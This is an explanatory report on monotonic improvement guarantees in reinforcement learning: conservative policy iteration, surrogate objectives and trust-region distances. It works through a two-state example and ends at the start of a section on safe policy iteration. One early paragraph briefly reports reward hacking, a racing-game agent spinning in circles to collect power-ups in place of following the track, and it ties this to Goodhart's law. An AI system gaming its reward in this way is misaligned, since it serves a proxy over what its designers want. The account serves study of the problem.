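# Monotonic improvement bounds in reinforcement learning: conservative policy iteration, safe policy iteration and trust regions

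## Policies, advantages and why a greedy update can lower the return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and learns to act so as to collect more reward. In most algorithms, the agent repeatedly gathers experience with its current behaviour, uses that experience to estimate which actions would have been better, and revises its behaviour accordingly. The revised behaviour is not guaranteed to earn more, because the estimates come from situations that the old behaviour led to, and the new behaviour may lead to different ones.

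A monotonic improvement bound is a lower limit on how much an agent's total reward changes when its policy changes by a limited amount. If that lower limit is above zero, the new policy is certain to earn more reward. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gave the first widely used bound of this kind, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended it to the kind of policy that a neural network represents. Both bounds rely on the same exact identity.

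### States, policies and returns

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s,a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability P(s'|s,a) of moving to each next state s'. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action. A starting distribution gives the probability of each first state. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. In general the sum is 1/(1−γ), which appears in nearly every formula below and is roughly the number of steps that matter.

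A policy π is a rule giving the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. Its return J(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent follows it:

J(π) = E[ r(s_0,a_0) + γ r(s_1,a_1) + γ² r(s_2,a_2) + … ]

The mathematics of this section uses only the reward the agent receives in training, and J always means the return under that reward. This proxy reward may differ from the true reward, which measures what the designers want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) recalls a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. Goodhart's law, attributed to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general pattern that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it hard enough. In the typical case that Skalse and colleagues sketch, both rewards rise together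 for a while, and then the true reward collapses as the proxy keeps climbing.

A problem with two states, X and Y, illustrates the definitions. The agent starts in X, and γ is 0.9. In X, action a gives a reward of 0.5 and keeps the agent there, while b gives 1 and moves it to Y. In Y, action c gives 0.5 and returns the agent to X, while d gives 0 and keeps it in Y. The current policy π chooses a in X and c in Y, so the agent never leaves X, receives 0.5 at every step, and has a return of 0.5/(1−0.9) = 5.

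Two value functions break the return down by state. V^π(s) is the return the agent would get by starting in s and following π. Q^π(s,a) is the return from taking action a in s first and following π afterwards, so that

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · (average of V^π(s') over the next state s').

The advantage A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s) measures how much better it is to take action a once in state s and then follow π than to follow π from the start. Since V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s,a) over actions drawn from π, the advantage averages to zero over those actions in every state.

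In the example, V^π is 5 in X and 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5 in Y.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q^π | A^π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | a | 0.5 | X | 5 | 0 |
| X | b | 1 | Y | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Y | c | 0.5 | X | 5 | 0 |
| Y | d | 0 | Y | 4.5 | −0.5 |

One more object is needed, the discounted state distribution d^π, which records how often the policy visits each state, with later visits weighing less:

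d^π(s) = (1−γ) · Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s when the agent follows π)

The factor 1−γ makes d^π sum to one over the states. In the example, the agent stays in X forever under the current policy, so d^π is 1 on X and 0 on Y. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1−γ, while Schulman and colleagues leave it out of the state distribution. This report scales the distribution but not the return, as Rawat (2026) does in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, and converts formulas from other papers to match.

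### The performance difference lemma

Suppose the agent swaps π for some other policy π'. Kakade and Langford proved an exact formula for the change in return, which now goes by the name of the performance difference lemma:

J(π') − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · Σ_s d^π'(s) Σ_a π'(a|s) A^π(s,a)

The advantages belong to the old policy, but the states and the actions over which the formula averages them belong to the new one.

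The proof adds and subtracts the old policy's values along a path that the new policy generates. Let the agent follow π' through states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, collecting rewards r_0, r_1, r_2. By the definition of Q^π, the advantage of the action at time t equals r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t), on average over the next state. Multiply by γ^t and sum over time:

Σ_t γ^t [ r_t + γV^π(s_{t+1}) − V^π(s_t) ] = Σ_t γ^t r_t + Σ_t [ γ^{t+1} V^π(s_{t+1}) − γ^t V^π(s_t) ]

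The last sum telescopes. The +γV^π(s_1) from time 0 cancels the −γV^π(s_1) from time 1, and the same happens at every later step. This leaves −V^π(s_0) and a final term γ^T V^π(s_T), which goes to zero as T grows because values are bounded and γ is below 1.

The expected discounted sum of rewards is J(π'), because π' generated the path. The expected value of V^π(s_0) is J(π), because the starting state does not depend on the policy. So the expected discounted sum of π's advantages along a path generated by π' is exactly J(π') − J(π). Grouping the terms by state instead of by time gives the lemma, because the total discounted weight that π' places on state s is d^π'(s)/(1−γ).

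### Why exact policy iteration never hurts

Policy iteration is the classical method for solving a Markov decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are known. In each round, policy evaluation computes V^π for the current policy π by solving a system of linear equations, one for each state. Policy improvement then builds the greedy policy, which picks an action with the highest Q^π in every state.

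Schulman and colleagues point out that the lemma directly implies that this step cannot lower the return. In each state, the advantages of the old policy's own actions average to zero, and the best action is at least as good as the average, so the greedy action has an advantage of zero or more. Every term in the lemma's sum is therefore non-negative, whichever states the new policy visits.

Policy iteration stops when no action in any state has a positive advantage. By the lemma, any gain from switching to another policy would then have to come from terms that are all zero or less, so the current policy is optimal. Otherwise, applying the lemma with each state in turn as the starting point shows that the next update raises the value of at least one state and lowers none, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier policy. A finite problem has only finitely many deterministic policies, so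 policy iteration reaches an optimal one after finitely many rounds, as Bertsekas (2010) recounts in *Approximate Policy Iteration*.

In the example, one round is enough, and a second leaves the policy unchanged. The greedy policy takes b in X, where the advantage is 0.5, and keeps c in Y, where d has a negative advantage. The agent then alternates between the two states and earns 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and so on, for a return of (1 + 0.9 × 0.5)/(1 − 0.81), about 7.63.

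### Greedy steps on approximate values

Solving one equation per state is infeasible when the states are board-game positions or robot sensor readings, so practical algorithms fit an approximation V̂ from sampled experience and act greedily with respect to it. The estimated advantages then have small errors, and in some states the action with the highest estimated advantage will be a bad one.

How much harm can this do? Suppose V̂ lies within ε of V^π in every state, and let π' be the greedy policy for V̂. In any given state, π' looks at least as good as π when one adds up the immediate reward and the discounted value V̂ of the next state. Replacing V̂ by the correct V^π moves each side of that comparison by at most γε. So the average advantage of π' is at least −2γε in every state, and the lemma, which averages these numbers and multiplies by 1/(1−γ), gives

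J(π') ≥ J(π) − 2γε/(1−γ).

Kakade and Langford cite this guarantee as the best available for approximate greedy methods. In *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, Singh and Yee prove a similar result, in which V̂ approximates the values of the optimal policy and the loss is the shortfall from the optimum. The bound is again 2γε/(1−γ). They meant it to reassure researchers who had wondered whether tiny errors in a value function might lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour. It shows that a greedy policy does no worse than one that loses about 2ε at every step.

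Still, this bound gives little reassurance. The factor multiplying ε is 18 at γ = 0.9 and 198 at γ = 0.99. The inequality limits how far the return can fall but does not guarantee that it improves. Also, ε is the largest error over all states, which nobody can measure without already knowing the correct values.

Rawat notes that the bound describes the worst case and is not tight in general, but the two-state example reaches it exactly. Both true values are 5. In Y the greedy choice switches from c to d once V̂(Y) exceeds V̂(X) by more than 0.5/0.9, about 0.556. This happens if V̂ overestimates Y by 0.278 and underestimates X by the same amount. An error of less than 6 per cent therefore produces the policy that plays b in X and d in Y, called the candidate from here on. An agent that starts in X and follows the candidate collects a reward of 1, moves to Y and stays there earning nothing,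 so its return is 1, compared with 5 under the old policy. If the agent starts in Y, the return drops from 5 to 0, which matches the maximum drop of 2 × 0.9 × 0.278/0.1 = 5 that the bound allows with ε = 0.278.

An agent that follows the current policy also never visits Y, so it has no data about Y. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2018) describes this as a general difficulty. Simulating a policy to evaluate it underrepresents the states that the policy rarely reaches, so the estimates there may be badly wrong, and the improvement step relies on those estimates. The problem is worst when the environment has little randomness of its own, because the agent then sees few states.

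### Policy oscillation

An algorithm that repeats approximate greedy steps may never settle on one policy. In policy oscillation, the policies start to repeat in a cycle after a few rounds. Bertsekas gives a two-state example in which each state's value is estimated as a single weight w times the state's number, so the second state's estimated value is always twice the first's.

With the same approximation, greedy updates cycle between policies in the running example. Let V̂ be w in X and 2w in Y, where w is fitted by least squares to the exact values of the current policy π, with each state weighted by d^π. There is no sampling noise, so the only error comes from representing two state values with one weight. For every w the fit produces, the greedy policy plays b in X. In Y, it plays d if w is above 0.556 and c if w is below.

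| Policy in use | Return from X | Fitted w | Next greedy policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a in X, c in Y | 5 | 5 | b in X, d in Y |
| b in X, d in Y | 1 | 0.03 | b in X, c in Y |
| b in X, c in Y | 7.63 | 4.54 | b in X, d in Y |

The return starts at 5, then alternates between 1 and 7.63 forever. Every second round the algorithm reaches the best possible policy, and in the next round it replaces that policy with the worst. The first row is the most troubling because the fit is perfect in the only state the agent visits. The estimate for Y is 10, while the true value is 5, and that estimate is pure extrapolation.

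Bertsekas stresses in the 2018 survey that the policies in such a cycle need not be good, and that there is often no way to compare them with the optimum. In the earlier survey, he suspects that oscillation caused the poor scores of approximate policy iteration in Tetris. Convergence does not guarantee a good policy either. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) gives examples in which the policy reliably converges to one that is arbitrarily far from optimal, even though some value function in the class would produce the optimal policy.

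Fitting the value function better does not always prevent this. An appendix to *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) describes a small problem in which temporal-difference learning, a standard way of fitting value functions, receives data from the optimal policy itself and still converges to values whose greedy policy is wrong. Getting the policy right only requires ranking one state above another, but the value function with the smallest squared error can reverse that ranking.

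If the evaluation error in every round is at most δ, Bertsekas shows that the policies eventually come within 2γδ/(1−γ)² of optimal, or within 2γδ/(1−γ) if they converge. At γ = 0.9 these bounds are 180δ and 18δ. He adds that experiments often show the bounds to be conservative, with a few rounds delivering most of the eventual improvement. Greedy updates work in many problems, but there is no guarantee before a given update that it won't lower the return, as in the drop from 7.63 to 1.

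### The surrogate objective

The agent cannot use the performance difference lemma directly to choose a new policy, because the right-hand side depends on d^π', the distribution of states that the new policy would visit. Finding d^π' requires running the new policy, but the agent's data come from π and follow d^π.

The usual way out is to use the states one has. The policy advantage of a candidate π' is the average advantage of its actions over the states that the current policy visits:

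𝔸_π(π') = Σ_s d^π(s) Σ_a π'(a|s) A^π(s,a)

The surrogate objective is the estimate of J(π') that results from putting this average into the lemma:

L_π(π') = J(π) + 𝔸_π(π')/(1−γ)

The surrogate L differs from the exact formula only in using d^π in place of d^π'. It therefore accounts for the new policy's different actions but ignores the different states they lead to. An algorithm that maximises L is optimising a proxy for J, whether or not J is the return its designers care about.

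For small policy changes, replacing the new policy's state distribution with the old one's changes the estimated return only at second order. Let π_θ be a family of policies that varies smoothly with θ and equals π at θ = θ_0, and let g_θ(s) = Σ_a π_θ(a|s) A^π(s,a) be the average advantage of π_θ in state s. By the lemma, J(π_θ) − J(π) is 1/(1−γ) times the sum over states of d^π_θ(s) · g_θ(s). By the product rule, the derivative of this sum has two parts, one with the derivative of the state distribution times g and the other with the state distribution times the derivative of g. At θ_0 the first part vanishes, because there g is the old policy's own average advantage, which is zero in every state. The second part, multiplied by 1/(1−γ), is the derivative of the surrogate L at θ_0. So L and J have the same value and the same slope at the current policy.

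The surrogate can be very inaccurate for policies far from the current one. For example, one candidate plays b in X and d in Y. The current policy visits only X, where b has an advantage of 0.5, so the candidate's policy advantage is 0.5 and its surrogate is 5 + 0.5/0.1 = 10. Its real return is 1, and even the optimal return is only 7.63.

The surrogate also does not depend on what the candidate does in Y, because d^π puts no weight there. The optimal policy, which takes b in X and c in Y, also scores 10, so maximising L alone would leave a tie between the best policy and the worst.

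The lemma gives the exact change when the advantages are averaged over the candidate's state distribution, d^π'. An agent that follows the candidate is in X only at the first step, so d^π' is 0.1 on X and 0.9 on Y. The average advantage is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.4, and dividing by 1−γ = 0.1 gives −4, which matches the fall in return from 5 to 1. Summing the discounted advantages step by step gives the same result, with a gain of 0.5 at the first step and a loss of 0.5 before discounting at every later step, for a total of 0.5 − 4.5 = −4.

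The example also shows the first-order agreement. Suppose the new policy follows the candidate with probability α at each step and the current policy otherwise, which is the mixture update Kakade and Langford proposed. Solving the two value equations gives J = 5 + 5α − 9α², while the surrogate is 5 + 5α. At α = 0 both equal 5 and have slope 5, and they differ by 9α².

Schulman and colleagues conclude that a small enough step that raises L will also raise J, but that the matching slopes don't determine how small the step must be. Finding that size requires a bound on the second-order gap between L and J, which in turn requires a way to measure how far apart two policies are.

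### Measuring the distance between policies

In each state, a policy is a probability distribution over actions, so any measure of distance between distributions can compare two policies in that state. The bounds in this literature use two such measures.

The total variation distance, TV for short, is half the summed absolute difference between the probabilities:

D_TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

The total variation distance D_TV runs from 0 to 1 and equals the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time are at distance ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. In proofs, it is useful that we can draw an action from each of two policies so that the actions match with probability 1 − D_TV. The distance is then the probability that the new policy's action differs from the old one's.

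The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is

D_KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i/q_i),

in units called nats when the logarithm is the natural one. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it is asymmetric. From the fair coin to the biased one it is 0.51 nats, and from the biased coin to the fair one 0.37. It becomes infinite when p gives some probability to an outcome that q rules out. Its appeal is practical, since it is smooth and easy to estimate from samples for the policies that neural networks produce.

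Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures:

D_TV(p, q)² ≤ ½ D_KL(p‖q)

For the coins, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.26 or 0.18, depending on the direction of the KL divergence. Schulman and colleagues use a weaker form without the factor ½. In both forms, limiting the KL divergence also limits the total variation distance, so a theorem stated in terms of TV yields an algorithm that controls KL.

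In the example, the current policy and the candidate never choose the same action in either state. Their total variation distance is therefore 1 in both states, the maximum, and their KL divergence is infinite. A trust region admits only policies within a fixed KL divergence of the current one, so it would exclude this candidate at any finite radius.

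## Conservative policy iteration

The surrogate objective has the same gradient as the return at the current policy, so a small enough step that improves the surrogate also improves the return. In 2002, Kakade and Langford worked out how small the step has to be for one kind of update and used the result to build an algorithm called conservative policy iteration (CPI).

They judged the existing methods by whether some measure of performance is sure to improve at every update, how hard it is to check whether a given update improves it, and how good the policy is after a reasonable number of updates. They did not ask what policy a method eventually reaches, since they cared only about policies that an agent can find in reasonable time.

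Greedy updates on approximate values fail the first question because their guarantee only limits how much worse the policy can get, so there is no guaranteed improvement to check for the second. Policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the return, pass the first question but have difficulty with the second. Kakade and Langford's example is a corridor with a reward at the far end, where two of the three actions lead backwards. With 50 states, an agent that picks actions at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal. Until it does, any sensible estimate of the gradient is zero. The true gradient is tiny, so this estimate is close in size, but it gives no direction to move in.

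In a second example, with only two states, the agent initially spends 20 per cent of its time in one of them. As it learns to collect reward in the other, that share falls as low as 10^-7, and learning in the neglected state nearly stops. The return then plateaus for a long time. Kakade and Langford concluded that the return from the real starting state is the wrong objective to optimize, because it gives almost no weight to improvements in states the agent rarely visits, even when the best policy depends on them.

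### A restart distribution and a policy chooser

Their remedy requires two ingredients. The first is a restart distribution μ, chosen by the designer, from which the agent's starting state can be drawn. This is a weaker requirement than knowing all the transition probabilities, but much stronger than learning from a single stream of experience without restarts. Such restarts are usually possible in a simulator but not in the physical world. CPI then improves J_μ, the return when the first state is drawn from μ. Any optimal policy maximises both J_μ and the return from the real start, but the two objectives may rank suboptimal policies differently.

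In the two-state example, restarts let the surrogate distinguish the best policy (b in X, c in Y) from the worst (b in X, d in Y). The two policies tied when every run started in X. If half the runs start in Y, the current policy's state distribution puts 0.95 on X and 0.05 on Y. The best policy then has a policy advantage of 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the worst has 0.475 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45, a difference of only 0.025.

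The second ingredient is a procedure that takes the current policy and μ and returns a candidate policy whose policy advantage is within some tolerance τ of the largest possible. Kakade and Langford write the tolerance as ε and call the procedure an ε-greedy policy chooser, which is unrelated to the ε-greedy exploration rule that takes occasional random actions. They treat the procedure as a black box, but note that ordinary regression can supply one. Suppose a fitted function estimates the advantages, and its largest error over actions in each state, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is at most τ/2. The policy that acts greedily on the fitted function then falls short of the largest possible policy advantage by at most τ/2 from overrating the chosen action and τ/2 from underrating the best one, for a total of at most τ.

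Because the errors are averaged, a large error in a rarely visited state does little harm, whereas it can make the guarantee for plain greedy updates useless.

### The mixture update and its guarantee

Since switching outright to a candidate with a positive policy advantage can lower the return, CPI moves only part of the way:

π_new(a|s) = (1−α) π(a|s) + α π'(a|s)

In effect, the agent flips a biased coin at every step to decide which of the two policies picks the action.

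Let g(s) = Σ_a π'(a|s) A^π(s,a) be the candidate's expected advantage in state s, and let ε be the largest absolute value of g(s) over all states. The policy advantage 𝔸 is the average of g over the current policy's states. Kakade and Langford's Theorem 4.1 guarantees, for every α between 0 and 1, that

J(π_new) − J(π) ≥ α/(1−γ) · ( 𝔸 − 2αγε / (1−γ(1−α)) ).

Scaling values by 1−γ does not change the form of the inequality, because it multiplies both sides by the same factor. At α = 1 the bound becomes 𝔸/(1−γ) − 2γε/(1−γ). The penalty is the same as the one for approximate greedy updates, except that ε is the candidate's largest expected advantage instead of the largest value error.

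The proof rests on counting the moments at which the candidate acts. In any state, the new policy's expected advantage is α g(s), since the old policy's own advantages average to zero. The performance difference lemma, written as a sum over time, therefore gives

J(π_new) − J(π) = α Σ_t γ^t · E[ g(s_t) when the agent follows π_new ].

Now let c_t be the number of times the coin has picked the candidate before time t. The chance that it never has is (1−α)^t, and the chance that it has at least once is ρ_t = 1 − (1−α)^t. If it never has, the old policy made every choice so far, and the state at time t has exactly the distribution it would have had under π. If it has, the agent could be anywhere, but g is at least −ε wherever it is. So

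E[g(s_t) under π_new] ≥ (1−ρ_t) · E[g(s_t) under π] − ρ_t ε ≥ E[g(s_t) under π] − 2ρ_t ε.

The last step holds because the old average is at most ε, so losing a fraction ρ_t of it subtracts at most another ρ_t ε.

It remains to add up over time. The discounted sum of E[g(s_t) under π] is 𝔸/(1−γ), which gives the theorem's first term. The penalties add up to

2αε Σ_t γ^t (1 − (1−α)^t) = 2αε · ( 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−α)) ) = 2α²γε / ( (1−γ)(1−γ(1−α)) ),

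which is the second.

The proof also shows why a small step is safe. The candidate policy gains an advantage by acting once, which happens with probability α at each step. It lowers performance below what the surrogate predicts only if it acts once to move the agent off the old policy's path, and then again in a state where its choice is bad. For small α, the probability that the candidate has acted before time t is about tα, so the penalty is about 2α²γε/(1−γ)². Halving α halves the gain but quarters the penalty, so if 𝔸 is positive, some positive α gives a net improvement.

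### How much the theorem certifies

The bad candidate in the two-state example plays b in X and d in Y. When runs start in X, its 𝔸 and ε are both 0.5. The true change in return is 5α − 9α², as before, and the theorem's lower bound on it is 5α − 9α²/(0.1 + 0.9α).

| α | True change in return | Theorem's guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | +0.006 | +0.006 |
| 0.046 | +0.211 | +0.095 |
| 0.111 | +0.444 | 0 |
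| 0.278 | +0.694 | −0.595 |
| 1 | −4 | −4 |

The best step is α = 0.278, with a gain of 0.69. The theorem guarantees an improvement only for α below 0.111, and the largest gain it guarantees is about 0.095, near α = 0.046.

The gap comes from the proof's assumption that an agent that leaves the old policy's path never returns to it. In the example it returns quickly, because the old policy plays c in Y, which takes the agent back to X. At any time after the first step, the agent is in Y with probability α, while the proof allows for a probability of 1 − (1−α)^t, which approaches 1 as t grows.

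Kakade and Langford remark that a two-state problem can make the bound exact for every α, but they don't construct one. The original example becomes such a problem if c instead keeps the agent in Y, still with a reward of 0.5. Both states still have a value of 5 under the current policy and every advantage in the table stays the same, but one candidate action in X now leaves the agent in Y permanently. The true change in return then equals the theorem's guarantee, and every α above 0.111 lowers the return. Both problems have the same 𝔸, ε and γ, so guaranteeing a larger improvement or a larger step requires more information than those three numbers.

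### A step size from known quantities

The theorem still contains ε, a maximum over all states, which the agent usually can't measure. Kakade and Langford replace it with R, the largest possible reward, for rewards between 0 and R. With their scaling of values by 1−γ, a return also lies between 0 and R, and no advantage exceeds R in size. Replacing ε by R, and the denominator 1−γ(1−α) by the smaller 1−γ, leaves

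gain ≥ α/(1−γ) · ( 𝔸 − 2αR/(1−γ) ).

This is a downward parabola in α. Its peak is at

α = (1−γ)𝔸 / 4R, where the guaranteed gain is 𝔸²/8R.

Without the scaling, the same step is (1−γ)²𝔸/4R and the gain is (1−γ)𝔸²/8R. The guaranteed improvement grows with the square of the policy advantage, so halving the advantage reduces the guarantee to a quarter.

For the two-state example, R is 1 and the formula gives α = 0.00125, with a guaranteed gain of 0.003 on a return of 5. This step is over 200 times smaller than the best one, mostly because the formula replaces the denominator's 1−γ(1−α) and allows for an advantage as large as 1 on the scaled measure, where the actual value is 0.05. But the agent needs to estimate only 𝔸, which it can do by sampling.

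### The algorithm

Each round of CPI has four steps, for a chosen tolerance τ and an acceptable probability of failure δ.

1. Call the policy chooser to obtain a candidate π'.
2. Run trajectories from μ to obtain an estimate 𝔸̂ of the policy advantage that is accurate to within τ/3.
3. If 𝔸̂ is below 2τ/3, stop and return the current policy.
4. Otherwise mix in the candidate with α = (1−γ)(𝔸̂ − τ/3)/4R, and go back to the first step.

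To collect samples for the second step, the agent starts from μ and follows π, accepting the current state with probability 1−γ at each time step, so that the accepted state follows the current policy's discounted distribution. It then takes a uniformly random action and returns to π, and the rewards from that action onward estimate Q^π for that state and action. Multiplying this estimate by the number of actions and by π'(a|s) − π(a|s) gives a nearly unbiased estimate of 𝔸. The number of trajectories needed grows with R²/τ² and with the square of the number of actions, but does not depend on the number of states.

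Subtracting τ/3 in the last step guards against an estimate that is too high. Whenever the algorithm updates, 𝔸̂ is at least 2τ/3, so the true advantage is at least τ/3, and the step-size formula guarantees a gain of at least (τ/3)²/(8R) = τ²/(72R). The scaled return can't exceed R, so the algorithm stops after at most 72R²/τ² calls to the policy chooser.

When the algorithm stops, the last candidate's true policy advantage is below τ. The policy chooser always returns a candidate whose advantage is within τ of the largest possible, so every policy's advantage is below 2τ. These guarantees hold with probability at least 1−δ, because an unrepresentative sample can make the advantage estimate inaccurate.

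With rewards up to 1 and τ = 0.01, the limit is 720,000 calls. The guaranteed improvement is also in J_μ, so the return from the real starting state may fall along the way. Kakade and Langford say that one update can't, in general, improve both. They suggest restarting from a blend of μ and the real starting distribution, which can improve both when the current policy has large advantages in the states it actually visits, but they do not work this out formally.

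### How good the final policy is

A small policy advantage does not yet make a good policy. It could be small because all advantages are small, or because the large ones lie in states that the current policy hardly ever visits. Let D be the real starting distribution, π* an optimal policy, and d^{π,μ} the discounted state distribution of π when runs start from μ. If no policy has a policy advantage above some level κ, then

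J_D(π*) − J_D(π) ≤ κ/(1−γ) · max_s [ d^{π*,D}(s) / d^{π,μ}(s) ] ≤ κ/(1−γ)² · max_s [ d^{π*,D}(s) / μ(s) ].

The first inequality applies the performance difference lemma to π*, which expresses the shortfall as an average of advantages over the states that π* visits. This average is at most the average over the states that π visits, multiplied by the largest ratio of π*'s state distribution to π's. The second inequality holds because the first state of every run is drawn from μ, so d^{π,μ}(s) is at least (1−γ)μ(s).

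The ratio is the mismatch factor. In the two-state example, the optimal policy spends 47 per cent of its discounted time in Y. If every run starts in X, the initial policy never visits Y and the factor is infinite. If half the restarts are in Y, d^{π,μ} assigns Y probability 0.05 and the factor is about 9.5.

Kakade and Langford stress that their guarantees do not depend explicitly on the number of states, but the mismatch factor reintroduces some of that dependence. With uniform restarts over N states, the second ratio is N times the optimal policy's largest visit frequency. This is small if the optimal policy spreads its visits evenly over many states, and close to N if it spends nearly all its time in one state. Kakade and Langford conclude that some optimal policies are easier to learn than others, and suggest choosing μ from prior knowledge of which states a good policy is likely to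 visit.

Even with two states, the worst-case bounds are large. With uniform restarts, the second ratio is 1.05, and on the scaled measure the bound on the shortfall is about 210τ. At τ = 0.01 this is 2.1, which is useless when the return can't exceed 1. To certify a shortfall of at most 0.1, τ has to be about 0.0005, and the worst-case limit on calls rises to about 320 million.

### Comparison with other approximate schemes

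*Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) compares CPI's cautious updates with those of several related algorithms, giving each the same approximate greedy step with error τ. Approximate policy iteration (API) switches fully to the greedy policy at every iteration. CPI(α) is CPI with a small fixed step. Policy search by dynamic programming (PSDP) keeps every greedy policy and runs them in sequence, newest first, so its behaviour changes more and more slowly. Non-stationary policy iteration, NSPI(m), loops over only the last m policies. The table omits factors of 1/(1−γ).

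| Scheme | Iterations | Policies in memory | States the restart distribution has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| API | log(1/τ) | 1 | All that any sequence of policies can reach |
| CPI | 1/τ² | One per iteration | Those the optimal policy visits |
| CPI(α) | log(1/τ)/α | One per iteration | All that any sequence of policies can reach |
| PSDP | log(1/τ) | One per iteration | Those the optimal policy visits |
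| NSPI(m) | log(1/τ) | m | Those the optimal policy visits, plus a remainder that shrinks as m grows |

The last column shows CPI's advantage. Its guarantee is finite whenever the restarts cover the optimal policy's states, while in some problems the corresponding constant for API is infinite. Scherrer therefore calls CPI's guarantee arbitrarily better than API's. However, CPI needs exponentially more iterations. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) reduces CPI's iteration count to the order of log(1/τ)/τ, but the 2014 comparison shows that this faster rate comes with one of the weaker coverage constants. CPI also has to store every policy it has mixed in. By these measures PSDP looks better than both, since it has nearly the same guarantee as CPI and needs about as few iterations as API.

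CPI as published took several million iterations to stop on a trial problem with 100 states, so Scherrer left it out of the main experiments. He instead ran CPI(0.1) and CPI+, which tries the certified step size and repeated doublings of it, then keeps the best. On about 800 randomly generated problems with 50 to 200 states, CPI+ usually converged in fewer than 10 iterations and always in fewer than 20. API had the worst average result and the most variable results. CPI(0.1) and CPI+ did about as well as PSDP on average, but PSDP was the most consistent. The differences shrank as the environments became more random, which fits the theory because randomness makes every policy visit more states.

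So mixing helped, but the certified step size was too slow to be practical. The comparison also assumes that a greedy step with error τ is equally hard for every scheme. Scherrer cautions that this may not hold, because CPI searches among random mixtures and API among deterministic policies.

### Later variants

Seventeen years after CPI was introduced, it had been applied only to toy problems. *Deep Conservative Policy Iteration* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2019) adapted it to neural networks by modifying the deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that learns action values from a store of past experience. A second network approximates the mixture, so the agent does not have to store all its earlier policies. Each update applies one step of bootstrapping to the value estimates, and the training data come from old policies as well as the current one. Each change breaks an assumption of the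 theorem, and Vieillard and colleagues state that the scheme no longer has CPI's guarantees.

They kept the form of the step-size formula. The mixing rate is a running average of the estimated policy advantage divided by a running maximum of the estimated values, times a constant that they tune. On Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole for up to 500 steps, this version averaged about 480 over 50 random seeds with a standard deviation near 20, while DQN averaged about 300 with a standard deviation near 200. Small constant rates were also stable but learned slowly, and larger ones learned faster but were less stable. The adaptive version beat DQN on 15 of 20 Atari games and more than doubled its score on a few, though learning was less steady than on Cartpole. The Cartpole comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers did not tune DQN for it and say that tuning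 would probably have made DQN steadier.

*Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2022) reduces the number of samples CPI needs. CPI takes about 1/τ² rounds, and each round needs about 1/τ² samples for an estimate accurate to τ, so the total is of order 1/τ⁴. Consecutive policies in CPI are nearly the same, so the new algorithm reuses old data by carrying earlier estimates forward with momentum-like weights. It needs order 1/τ³ samples to find the same kind of policy as CPI, one over which no other policy in the class has a policy advantage greater than the tolerance. If every mixture of policies in the class already covers the states that the optimal policy visits, the agent doesn't need restarts, and the number of samples needed to come close to optimal falls from order 1/τ³ to 1/τ², a factor of 100 at τ = 0.01. This guarantee holds up to an error that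 depends on how well the class can represent greedy policies.

Function approximation remains the main weakness of CPI. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025) argue in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* that CPI's theory relies on accurate values for essentially every state and action, and that its guarantees often fail without them. This criticism applies to implementations that compute the advantage and the step size from a fitted value function. The 2002 algorithm is less vulnerable because it checks each candidate with fresh runs from μ, so a poor value function limits its progress but does not make an update unsafe. That check is too demanding for most practical systems.

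Conservative reliable policy iteration chooses a value function that is provably no higher than the true values, then picks the mixing rate that maximises a lower bound on the gain over that estimate. The real return can still fall from one round to the next, but it can't fall below the estimate, and the estimate never decreases. In a test on a chain of 50 states with rewards in only two of them, CPI learned so slowly that it did poorly. In an inventory problem, CPI's value estimates were often very close to the truth, yet its policies were worse than those of the plain greedy version of the new method, whose estimates are deliberately low. The new methods can stall when the function class contains no estimate that satisfies the constraints and improves on the last.

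*Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) extends the mixture update to two-player games in which each player sees only part of the situation and one player's gain is the other's loss. It averages each player's improved policy into their current one, as in the 2002 algorithm.

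## Safe policy iteration and step sizes chosen from data

Conservative policy iteration takes tiny steps because its step-size formula assumes the worst case, in which the candidate differs completely from the current policy and has advantages as large as the rewards permit. *Safe Policy Iteration* (Pirotta, Restelli and colleagues, 2013) keeps the mixture update but replaces these worst cases with properties of the actual current and candidate policies. In each round, the algorithm picks the update that maximises a lower bound on the gain, and it stops when no update has a positive bound. The journal version, also titled *Safe Policy Iteration* (Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues, 2021), tightens the bound, adds a third scheme and gives the number of samples each scheme needs.

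### How far the visited states can shift

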